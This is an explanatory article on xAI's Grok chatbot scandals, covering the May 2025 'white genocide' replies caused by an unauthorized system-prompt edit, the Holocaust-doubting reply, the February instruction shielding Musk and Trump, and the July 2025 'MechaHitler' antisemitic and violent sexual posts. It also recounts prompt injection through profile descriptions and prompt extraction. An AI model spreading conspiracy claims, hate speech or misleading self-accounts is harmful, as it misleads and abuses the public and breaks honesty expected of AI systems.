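# The Grok controversies: an AI developer that courts provocation

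## Grok, its maker, and why other chatbot makers avoid embarrassment

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. Like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, it runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word and writes its answers by doing so repeatedly. Musk also controls X, the social network formerly named Twitter, where anyone can tag @grok under a post and get an answer that everyone reading the thread can see.

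Musk promotes Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considers "woke", his word for progressive bias and excessive caution. Grok has also been involved in a series of scandals. The Independent's *What you need to know about Grok and the controversies surrounding it*, an overview from January 2026, covers replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, posts that praised Adolf Hitler, answers that echoed Musk's opinions, and sexualized images of women and children. Observers disagree about whether xAI courts such scandals, tolerates them or fails to prevent them. Understanding why chatbot makers normally work hard to avoid scandals helps in judging between these views.

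### Musk's complaint about other chatbots

Musk's quarrel with OpenAI is older than xAI. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018, and began attacking it publicly once ChatGPT had become a success. In December 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained on Twitter that people were coaxing racist and sexist answers out of his company's tools and then taking offence at them. Musk opposed any filter on such answers. According to Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’*, he replied that training AI to be "woke" meant training it to lie, and called the danger "deadly".

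Two months later, a Twitter user asked ChatGPT whether someone should say a racial slur that nobody would hear if it would stop a bomb from killing people. ChatGPT answered no, saying that a slur is morally unacceptable in any situation. Musk replied, "Concerning." By April, according to The Washington Times (2023), many conservatives had posted examples of chatbots refusing to give one side of disputes over climate change or gender identity.

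Many of these posts complained about over-refusal, when a chatbot refuses a harmless or legitimate request. The bomb puzzle was somewhat different, because ChatGPT did answer, but gave a moral verdict that its critics found absurd. Musk combined the two complaints and added a charge of dishonesty. In a Fox News interview in April 2023, he said that ChatGPT was "being trained to be politically correct", which he described as "another way of saying untruthful things" (SFist, 2023). He announced a rival called TruthGPT, reasoning that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it (Fortune, 2023).

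Musk presented his position as an argument about safety, and it deserves to be considered as one. If developers train a model to state things they believe are false, they are training it to deceive, and a deceptive system is dangerous whatever its politics. The weak point is the step from "politically correct" to "untruthful", because a chatbot that declines to tell an offensive joke hasn't said anything false. A developer who trains a model towards his own idea of the truth also runs the same risk as the developers he criticises.

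### What xAI launched in November 2023

The chatbot that came out that autumn had a new name and a lighter tone. In *Announcing Grok* (2023), dated 3 November, xAI said it had modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the comic science fiction series. The company said Grok had "a rebellious streak" and told people who hate humour not to use it. It also said Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject, and described its knowledge of current events through X as a unique advantage.

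Musk's own demonstration of Grok was milder than the advertising. When someone asked for a cocaine recipe, Grok gave a joking refusal. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s AI startup xAI unveils Grok, its first generative AI chatbot* (2023) reports that the answer listed four mock steps, including a chemistry degree and a "clandestine laboratory in a remote location", then warned that this was a joke and that making cocaine is illegal and dangerous. *Elon Musk’s X.AI Reveals Generative AI Chatbot Grok* (2023) similarly contrasts Grok with ChatGPT, saying Grok would turn a question down with sarcasm where its rivals simply declined.

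The launch material promised an irreverent manner and a wider range of permitted answers. Irreverence carries little risk for a developer, because a model can joke and still refuse to give dangerous instructions. Permitting more answers is riskier, and xAI did set limits on this. In the announcement, it spoke of empowering users "subject to the law", serving people of all political views, and building safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

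xAI had a commercial reason to sell a personality. It had trained its first model, Grok-1, in a few months, and by the company's own figures the model beat GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but trailed GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, Grok-1 scored 73% and GPT-4 86.4%. A newcomer with a weaker model has to give people some other reason to pay, and xAI could offer attitude and live access to X. It planned to offer Grok to subscribers of X's Premium+ tier, so its first paying customers would be people who already paid for Musk's social network.

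### Who has owned Grok

xAI and X were at first separate companies, both controlled by Elon Musk. On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025) names the combined firm as XAI Holdings. Since Musk controlled both buyer and seller, the price is weak evidence of what an outsider would have paid. His stated purpose was to "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI acquires X at $33B valuation* (2025). The deal gave Grok's developer ownership of the network that supplied Grok with posts and an audience.

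SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Gerut (2026) calls the deal massive and unconventional in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. People familiar with the terms put xAI's share of the $1.25 trillion valuation at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June and raised about $75 billion (Michigan Public, 2026).

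Musk renamed xAI twice in 2026. He first mentioned the name "SpaceXAI" in May, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026), and the company's X account adopted it on 6 July, as Gizmodo (2026) reported with some relief. On 4 October he announced a further change to SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, after President Trump had urged people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*. All three names refer to the same business, which was still called xAI during the scandals of 2025 and early 2026. Ownership may change again. In autumn 2026 investors were weighing a possible merger of SpaceX with Tesla, Musk's car company, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Is Working With Nvidia, Apollo And Other Top Tech And Consulting*.

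### Four places where a developer sets behaviour

When Grok posts something appalling, the cause can lie in any of four places, which differ in how fast someone can change them and how many people the change requires.

The training data is the earliest influence on a chatbot's answers. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. Opinions, slurs and conspiracy theories in the text all leave the model with some tendency to repeat them. Developers can filter the data or add to it, but they can't easily foresee how that will affect a particular answer, and correcting a problem this way may take weeks or months of new training.

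Post-training covers the later stages of training, in which human or automated ratings shape how the model answers. In its launch announcement, xAI mentions human feedback and time spent by its "AI tutors". Post-training determines much of a chatbot's character, including how readily it refuses and how it handles politics. If raters reward bluntness, the model becomes blunter, often even on subjects the raters never saw.

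The system prompt is a set of instructions, written in ordinary sentences, that the developer places before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. A single employee with access can add a line and change an enormous number of answers within minutes, without retraining the model, and can delete the line just as quickly. xAI later said that an employee had caused the South Africa replies by making such a change without authorization.

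Last comes the surrounding software: the search tools, the programs that fetch posts from X and hand them to the model, the filters on what goes in and out. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched posts as one run of text, and it has no dependable way of telling an instruction from material that merely happens to be there. In August 2026 users exploited a related weakness and got Grok to post inflammatory text from their own profile descriptions, an episode that IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* recounts. The surrounding software can even decide which company's model does the work. In October 2026 Musk said that Grok Bot would draw on Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the rival developer Anthropic, as Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, reports. (Grok Bot is a paid assistant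 that carries out tasks for its users, down to telephoning businesses, as described in Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s Grok Bot is picking up the phone now* (2026). It is a different product from the @grok account that replies on X.)

These layers also affect one another. An instruction to speak bluntly may change a model's answers much more if its raters liked provocation than if its post-training made it cautious. This makes it hard to assign blame from outside, because the public sees only the finished answer. Asking Grok doesn't help, because a chatbot generates explanations of its errors as it generates all its text, by predicting plausible words. Unless someone has given it the engineering records, it has no more information about the cause than the user does. After the August incident, IBTimes UK printed Grok's own explanation, which was a "prompt-injection glitch".

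### Why a public reply bot is more exposed

Most chatbot errors are seen only by the user, because they happen in a private app. If the user shares a screenshot of a terrible answer, other people may suspect that the image is fake or that the user spent a long time provoking the answer.

The @grok account removes most of these obstacles. Its replies appear under the company's own name and are seen by people who didn't prompt it, and anyone can check that a post is real while it is still up. Other users can immediately ask the same question to see whether the fault repeats. If the system prompt contains a faulty instruction, the effects show up in hundreds of threads at once. Deleting the posts comes too late to help much. The Independent, for example, used screenshots to report on antisemitic posts that had apparently since disappeared from X.

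A private chatbot might give equally bad answers for weeks without a journalist hearing of it, so Grok's longer list of public scandals does not by itself prove that its model is worse. But xAI chose to put Grok on X, knowing that strangers there would do their best to embarrass it.

### Why a refusal usually costs less than a scandal

An ordinary developer reasons about such embarrassments roughly as follows. A user gets one shocking output and takes a screenshot, which spreads without the conversation that led to it. Altman complained about this in 2022, because people had worked to extract the racist answer and OpenAI still got the blame. Reporters then write about it because a famous product has produced something vile and a single image proves it. Advertisers and business customers who don't want to be associated with the story pull back or ask for assurances. A bank that planned to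 offer the chatbot to its own clients reconsiders. The developer responds by making the model refuse more requests.

A developer that wants to avoid embarrassment refuses too much because it cannot predict which request will end in a headline. It can only restrict kinds of request, and a rule broad enough to stop users from coaxing out a slur will also stop a historian who wants to know what a propaganda poster said. The developer accepts this because a scandal costs far more than a refusal. Let *p* be the chance that answering a certain kind of request causes a scandal, *S* the cost of that scandal, and *r* the goodwill lost by refusing. Refusing is the better choice whenever *p* × *S* is greater than *r*. Suppose, for illustration, that a scandal costs $10 million and an annoying refusal costs ten cents. Then the developer does better to refuse even if only one answer in fifty million would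 cause a scandal.

Developers also block outputs for other reasons. Many of the people who build these systems believe that some outputs do real harm, and they would block them even if no reporter noticed. Companies also want to avoid fines, damages, bans and lawyers' bills, which they can face even if no customer takes offence. The argument above concerns only reputational damage, meaning the loss of customers, advertisers, staff or investors because people publicly condemn what the company did. The argument matters because the risk of those losses should restrain even a developer with no scruples.

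The best evidence that controversy drives advertisers away comes from X. After Musk took over the network in 2022, controversial policy changes alienated major advertisers and advertising revenue plummeted, according to TechSpot (2025). By late 2024, the investment firm Fidelity had cut its valuation of X to $12 billion. Advertisers' interest revived after Donald Trump won re-election and gave Musk a post in the new administration, but this had more to do with Musk's standing in Washington than with anything X published. A chatbot funded by subscriptions is less vulnerable to losing advertisers than a social network is, but Grok and X have belonged to the same company since the merger of March 2025, so a Grok scandal can damage that company's advertising income from X.

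The other half of the comparison, that refusing does a company little harm, is less certain than it looks. The bomb puzzle became a story because people could screenshot over-refusal and laugh at it. The mockery doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much, since ChatGPT had gained millions of users within months of its debut. But it showed that cautious chatbots irritated some people enough to make them want another kind, and xAI built its marketing around those people.

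That marketing calls into question an assumption most companies never need to state, that their paying customers dislike shocking output. If they do, *S* is large and the rest of the argument follows. But a customer who subscribed to Grok because it answers questions other chatbots reject may not mind the same screenshot, or may enjoy it.

The argument also assumes that someone with power over the company minds the losses. SpaceX told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes, largely through a class of shares with ten votes each. Shareholders who dislike what Grok does can sell, but they cannot outvote him. Musk has also joked publicly about restrictions on Grok. In January 2026, while several countries were investigating Grok's sexualized images, he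 posted a picture of people in swimwear labelled "Grok 2025" beside one of the same people in hijabs labelled "Grok 2026 (RIP)", and joked that it was hard "to get the moderation just right", as Newsbeast reported in Greek in *Η ανάρτηση του Μασκ ως απάντηση στις έρευνες* (2026). The joke is weak evidence of company policy, and SpaceX's share filing lists Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes among the risks to the business, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

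If customers don't mind shocking output, or the owner doesn't mind losing those who do, what else would make an AI company careful?

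## The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

For several hours on 14 May 2025, the @grok account on X replied to questions about sport, television and pets by discussing an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa. Even people who enjoy offensive answers want their questions answered, so a chatbot maker has a reason to be careful whatever its customers' tastes.

### The replies, the deletions and the statement

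xAI later said that someone had changed the reply bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, reports that Grok began answering dozens of posts with information about "white genocide". Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

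The replies often began normally. When a baseball podcast's X account asked for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Another user asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok addressed the question briefly and then brought up "Kill the Boer", a chant from the struggle against apartheid, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). "Boer" can mean either an Afrikaner or a farmer. A picture of a dog prompted the same digression.

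Grok often discussed the claim that a genocide was happening without asserting it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes a reply about a baseball player's salary in which Grok called the claim "highly debated" and cited murder rates from AfriForum, a group that campaigns for Afrikaners. When users complained that it had gone off topic, Grok apologised and immediately returned to the subject of South Africa.

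The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. AFP wrote that Grok deleted them, while The Decoder suspected X. When a user asked Grok, it replied that X's moderation policies "likely play a role".

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday 15 May it posted a statement saying that an "unauthorized modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against the company's policies and "core values". Sam Altman of OpenAI had already posted a parody. He wrote that he was sure xAI would soon give a full and transparent explanation, then drifted into white genocide himself, as described in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

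### Violence on South African farms

Attacks on South African farms are real, and some are extremely brutal, but they are a small part of the violence in a country with more than 20,000 murders a year. Police and farmers' organisations count a few dozen killings on farms in a typical recent year, and the dead include Black farmers and farm workers as well as white landowners.

The 1948 United Nations convention defines genocide as certain acts, including killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. A high murder rate alone does not meet that definition. The claim about South Africa fails mainly on intent. Robbery appears to be the usual motive for farm attacks, and nobody has produced evidence of an organised campaign to exterminate white people. Those who believe there is one often cite the chant "Kill the Boer", which alarms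 many Afrikaners but does not prove that anyone is directing murders. In February 2025 a South African High Court judge, ruling on a bequest to a far-right group, dismissed the idea of a white genocide as imaginary.

So Grok misled people even when it hedged. In replies to people who had asked about baseball, it presented the claim of "white genocide" as an open dispute, though almost no one who studies the killings supports that claim.

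### How one instruction reached every conversation

The system prompt precedes every conversation, but most of its instructions do no harm where they are irrelevant. Some concern manner, such as keeping answers short, and others apply only under a condition, such as when a user asks about an election. An instruction to raise a particular subject has no such condition, so it applies even where the subject is irrelevant. A model that has learned to follow both its developer and its user will tend to do both, for example by giving Henderson's statistics and then turning to South Africa. Apologizing did not stop the replies about South Africa because the model received the same instruction again before its next reply.

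Grok's repeated references to "white genocide" don't by themselves prove that someone had edited its prompt. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of its chatbot Claude that talked about the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the question. If asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's researchers had found the parts of the model's network that represented the bridge and amplified them, without adding any instruction.

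Platformer compares the two cases and points out that Anthropic's method takes far more work. Two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media also suspected a change to the prompt, since editing it is the obvious way to change a bot very quickly if you don't care about side effects. Grok's behaviour changed and changed back within hours, which supports their suspicion.

People noticed the edit because it was clumsy and affected replies to unrelated questions, such as those about HBO. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the replies would have looked like Grok's ordinary opinions, and the edit might have gone unnoticed.

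### Grok's explanation of itself

Many users asked Grok what was going on, and it told one of them that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic. When CNBC asked, Grok replied, according to eWeek, that it "wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies". The two replies conflict, so believing the first requires a reason to reject the second.

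Grok also produced what it presented as the instruction. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes a version telling the chatbot to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", even in reply to unrelated questions. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci also shared a version she obtained from Grok.

These recitals deserve a little more weight than a chatbot's usual account of its own errors. The system prompt is part of the model's input, so the model can sometimes copy it correctly. But it can also generate a plausible fake, and by that afternoon Grok could search X and find many users' theories. Even experts struggle to tell a true copy from a false one. Two months later a user got a newer version, Grok 4 Heavy, to print what looked like its system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its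 system prompt*, concluded that he couldn't be sure it was genuine, because the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web.

Even a perfect copy of the instructions wouldn't identify who wrote them, because the model receives them as unsigned text. Grok would attribute the line to "my creators at xAI" whether it came from Musk, an engineer following orders or someone breaking the rules. Its statement is therefore modest evidence that the prompt contained such a line, but no evidence of who added it or with whose permission.

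### The February precedent

A similar incident had occurred in February 2025, when users on X discovered that Grok's system prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok draws on search results when it answers, so the instruction kept those sources out of its replies about who spreads misinformation.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its chief engineer, confirmed the change. Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) quotes him as saying that an employee made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk "was not involved at any point". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025),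 the employee had thought the change would help, and xAI reversed it after users reported it.

Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI didn't hide its prompts, so users had found the bad line and the company had removed it. He had a point, since a company that concealed its prompts might have kept the instruction for months. But openness helped only after the instruction was in use. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*.

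xAI's explanation in May implied that they couldn't, or at least weren't supposed to. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident," the company wrote, in a passage that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes. That makes the May change harder to excuse as an honest mistake. The February employee, as Babuschkin described him or her, simply hadn't asked. Whoever acted in May had to get round a check, although a person with high-level access may be able to skip one without much thought.

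### The reply about the Holocaust

On 15 May, the day after the South Africa replies, Grok cast doubt on the well-documented figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. It attributed the number to "mainstream" sources and wrote that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives".

Accounts of xAI's explanation conflict. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that the company attributed the reply to the earlier unauthorized change. The Decoder wrote in a 19 May update that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. One possible source of the confusion is the @grok account, which posts under the product's name and readily explains its own mistakes, so readers can take its guesses for company statements.

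The Decoder thought the rogue instruction might be connected to Grok's answer about the Holocaust. If the instruction was to distrust mainstream narratives in general, it could have led Grok to cast doubt on the Holocaust too. But the evidence for that wording comes from Grok's own output. Also, the off-topic replies had stopped on 14 May, and if xAI removed the whole instruction then, it can't have affected an answer written the next day. xAI said when the change was made but apparently not when it was removed.

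The authorized prompt may have contributed. In the prompts it published a few days later, xAI told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", as Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* notes. A general order to be sceptical doesn't specify which claims deserve doubt, so a model could easily apply it to well-documented history. If that happened, wording that xAI had approved was partly at fault. By 21 May Grok was answering questions about both the Holocaust and South Africa from mainstream scholarship.

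### Who changed the prompt?

There is good evidence that someone changed the prompt, but the replies cannot show whether the change was authorized. xAI did not name the person, publish the exact text, explain how anyone had bypassed the review, or say whether it had punished anybody.

Some of this silence is defensible. After Babuschkin blamed the former OpenAI employee in February, an engineer at OpenAI accused xAI's management of shifting blame onto a member of staff, and a company might well want to avoid doing that again. But xAI could have published the text of the instruction without exposing anyone, and outsiders could then have checked whether it also accounted for the Holocaust reply.

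Musk came under suspicion because of his public statements about South Africa, where he grew up. He had earlier accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". On 13 May, the day before the replies, he shared a video of white crosses along a South African road and added, "So many crosses." The original poster claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses belonged to a monument to murdered farmers of every race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. Grok had publicly contradicted its owner shortly before someone altered its instructions on the same subject.

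This makes Musk's involvement more likely than if he had never mentioned South Africa, but it also makes other explanations more likely. An employee who had watched Grok correct Musk might have tried to please him without being asked, a possibility Gizmodo raises. An employee who shared Musk's belief might have acted out of conviction. The subject was also in the news that week, because the Trump administration had just granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans.

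The time of the change, 3:15 a.m. in California, doesn't show who made it. An engineer could have been working overnight, but Musk was travelling in the Middle East with Trump, and Gizmodo worked out that it was early afternoon in Qatar. Gizmodo also recalled that in 2023 Musk demanded changes to Twitter's algorithm after a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl drew far more views than his own. That episode shows he would alter a product out of personal pique, but Gizmodo concedes that there is no proof he did so here.

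In February, Babuschkin made an explicit denial on Musk's behalf, but press coverage of the May statement records no similar denial. The difference may be significant, though companies leave things out of statements for many reasons. xAI also left the word "unauthorized" ambiguous. It used the word for a change that bypassed its review process, which could also be true of a change Musk asked for.

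Of the three explanations for xAI's scandals, deliberate provocation fits this one worst. The replies made Grok look broken and discredited the claim they were meant to spread, and xAI responded with deletions and a day of silence. A failure of control fits much better. But xAI had received a clear warning in February, and a second failure of the same kind only three months later gives some support to the view that the company tolerates risks it could reduce.

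### What became of the promised remedies

xAI promised to publish its system prompts, to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and to set up a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock.

The promise about review is almost impossible to assess because xAI never specified the new checks. The promise of a monitoring team is hardly easier to assess, because xAI doesn't appear to have announced that the team had started work or how many people were on it. An incident in July 2025 is discouraging evidence about both. When Grok posted antisemitic material that month, xAI said that a faulty update to the reply bot had been active for 16 hours, according to a copy of its statement on the Dutch page *Groks instructies*. A monitoring team may have existed but been slow, or lacked the power to switch the bot off. But a working team with that power should have stopped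 a public account from praising Hitler much sooner.

Within days of the incident, xAI published its prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website that keeps a dated record of each change. It was then more open about its prompts than most of its rivals. In November, *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude app. xAI's collection covered several versions of Grok, including the reply bot, and the institute wrote that the company "regularly releases" the full text.

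Published prompts are useful only if they match the ones in use, and in July 2025 xAI's did not. Willison found that the public collection had never included a line that xAI blamed for that month's antisemitic posts. He concluded that xAI was copying its prompts across by hand and urged it to automate publication. A few days later xAI promptly published another prompt change, and Willison (2025) linked to its dated record.

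Even an accurate collection of system prompts would leave much of Grok's behaviour unexplained. The Decoder reported that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. The site suspected that the company was steering Grok by other means. When someone called for openness about those as well, Babuschkin replied, "Good point." The suspicion may be wrong, since a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and AFP reported in May that Grok had recently called Musk the likely "biggest disinformation spreader on X". Still, system prompts reveal nothing about post-training or how xAI's training data is labelled. Business Insider obtained internal documents with instructions for the people who label that data to mark examples of "woke ideology".

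By 2026 xAI seems to have stopped updating its published prompts. A copy of its project list from autumn 2025 dates the last update to 2 September. Early in 2026, during the scandal over sexualized images, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* found that xAI had last revised the published safety guidelines two months before. At the end of May 2026, the tracking site SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page listed the latest change as six months old, which also suggests late 2025. In April, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. He didn't mention xAI, but he had followed its collection closely the year before and is unlikely to have forgotten it.

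A collection of prompts that nobody has touched for six months is probably out of date, since xAI revised Grok's prompts more than once in July 2025 alone. The old files are still a useful record of what xAI told Grok in 2025, but by the middle of 2026 a user had little reason to assume that they showed Grok's current instructions.

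## The "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, less than two months after xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, the @grok account praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced these posts to old instructions that had accidentally been added back to the bot's prompt. Its explanation was much fuller than the one it gave in May, but does not cover everything Grok posted that week.

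### From Musk's complaints to the apology

Musk had been complaining about Grok's politics for weeks. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media", although the answer was correct, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the replies included false claims, such as that second-hand smoke isn't real.

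On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The next day Grok told an X user that "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity" in Hollywood ruin films for people who notice them, according to Fast Company (2025). When another user asked whether a particular group was behind this, Grok named "Jewish executives". eWeek points out that in June Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic.

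By Sunday evening xAI had changed Grok's published prompt, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a 'politically incorrect' chatbot* (2025). New lines instructed Grok to treat opinions it found in the media as biased. They also told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, as long as it had good evidence for them. Users soon complained that Grok's answers tilted to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group.

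At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated some of the software that feeds the reply bot. It was already morning in Poland, where users found Grok answering political questions with obscene abuse, according to *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group concerned about AI risk.

The most notorious posts came some hours later. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll using stolen photographs, had celebrated the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. Grok identified a woman in a screenshot as Steinberg and added, "and that surname? Every damn time", a far-right catchphrase about Jewish names. When someone asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler and went on to recommend camps. After a user joked about MechaHitler, a villain in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*,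 Grok adopted the name. Other users got it to write violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, who reported seeing hundreds of posts about himself.

xAI switched off the reply bot at 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday, about 16 hours after the update. That night it announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". It had also deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X and a target of some of the sexual posts, resigned the next morning without saying whether the two were connected. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the same day, as it had planned. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, but the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI within about a week.

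xAI apologized late on Friday, 11 July, California time. It said that it was deeply sorry for the "horrific behavior that many experienced", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. Some users demanded MechaHitler back. Grok, which was posting again by then, told one person that MechaHitler had been "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated".

### The three lines that xAI blamed

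According to the copy of xAI's statement on *Groks instructies*, the update of 7 July added eleven old instructions to the reply bot's prompt. xAI called the code "deprecated", a programmers' term for code that has been withdrawn from use but not deleted. Several of the instructions were harmless, such as one to reply in the language of the post. xAI's engineers ran ablations, experiments in which they removed parts of the system to see which caused the behaviour, and blamed three lines.

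One line instructed Grok to "tell it like it is" and described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Post-training normally makes models avoid insulting groups of people, but this line gave Grok a reason to do it. The line also set no standard for what Grok could say, since both an accurate crime statistic and plain abuse might offend the politically correct.

Another line read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." Matching the tone of a hostile thread means being hostile, though whoever wrote the line may only have wanted Grok to answer jokes lightly and bereaved people gently. xAI found that the line made Grok follow earlier posts "as opposed to responding responsibly", and that the bot reinforced any hate speech already in the thread.

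The remaining line was an instruction to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat information already in the post. Grok therefore had to add something new, which xAI said could be "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user".

An invented example shows how the lines work together. A man posts a photograph of a new cycle lane and complains that it took away his parking space. A neighbour replies that cyclists always get their way. Someone else tags @grok and asks who is behind the lane. Without the old instructions, Grok would probably answer that the town council voted for it after a public consultation.

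Under the old instructions, Grok has to match the tone of the thread, so it grumbles too. It also has to be engaging and add something new, and the easiest material to build on is the neighbour's idea that cyclists are a pampered group. Post-training might still keep it from sneering at a whole group, but the prompt includes an instruction not to worry about offending the people who would object. So Grok writes that the Lycra crowd has struck again, as it always does. A delighted reader then asks what else the Lycra crowd is planning. Grok's sneer is now part of the tone it has to match, so its next reply will probably be worse.

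On 8 July the thread was about a supposedly Jewish woman rejoicing over dead children, and neo-Nazi accounts were urging Grok to go further. As screenshots spread, more people joined in. 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok may also have searched X, found its own most scandalous posts and continued in the same style. This is a guess, but something similar happened a week later. xAI admitted that when people asked Grok 4 for its surname, the model searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison recorded that xAI then instructed the model not to rely on outside sources about its own identity.

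xAI's finding is plausible, but the company published no numbers. Outsiders don't know how often Grok produced antisemitic replies with all the instructions in place, how often it did so without each line, or whether it took all three lines to cause the problem. Even the wording is slightly uncertain, because xAI's statement quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context" that is missing from its own list. And an ablation is informative only about the system on which engineers run it. If removing a line stops the bad replies, then Grok needed that line to produce them, but a different model might have received the same line and behaved perfectly well.

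### The published line and the older replies

Many people blamed the published line about "politically incorrect" claims, which is easy to confuse with the old line about offending "politically correct" people. For instance, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes the old line almost in the words of the published one. The published line required evidence for the claims, but the old one was about the audience and had no such requirement. xAI added the published line on purpose and says it restored the old one by mistake.

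xAI evidently did not think that the published line was the problem. After the apology it brought the permission back in a stricter form, which asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". What happened next is less clear. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the permission in Grok 4's prompt after an update on 15 July, while BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that the update seemed to have removed it. xAI kept separate prompts for different versions of Grok, so both reports may be accurate.

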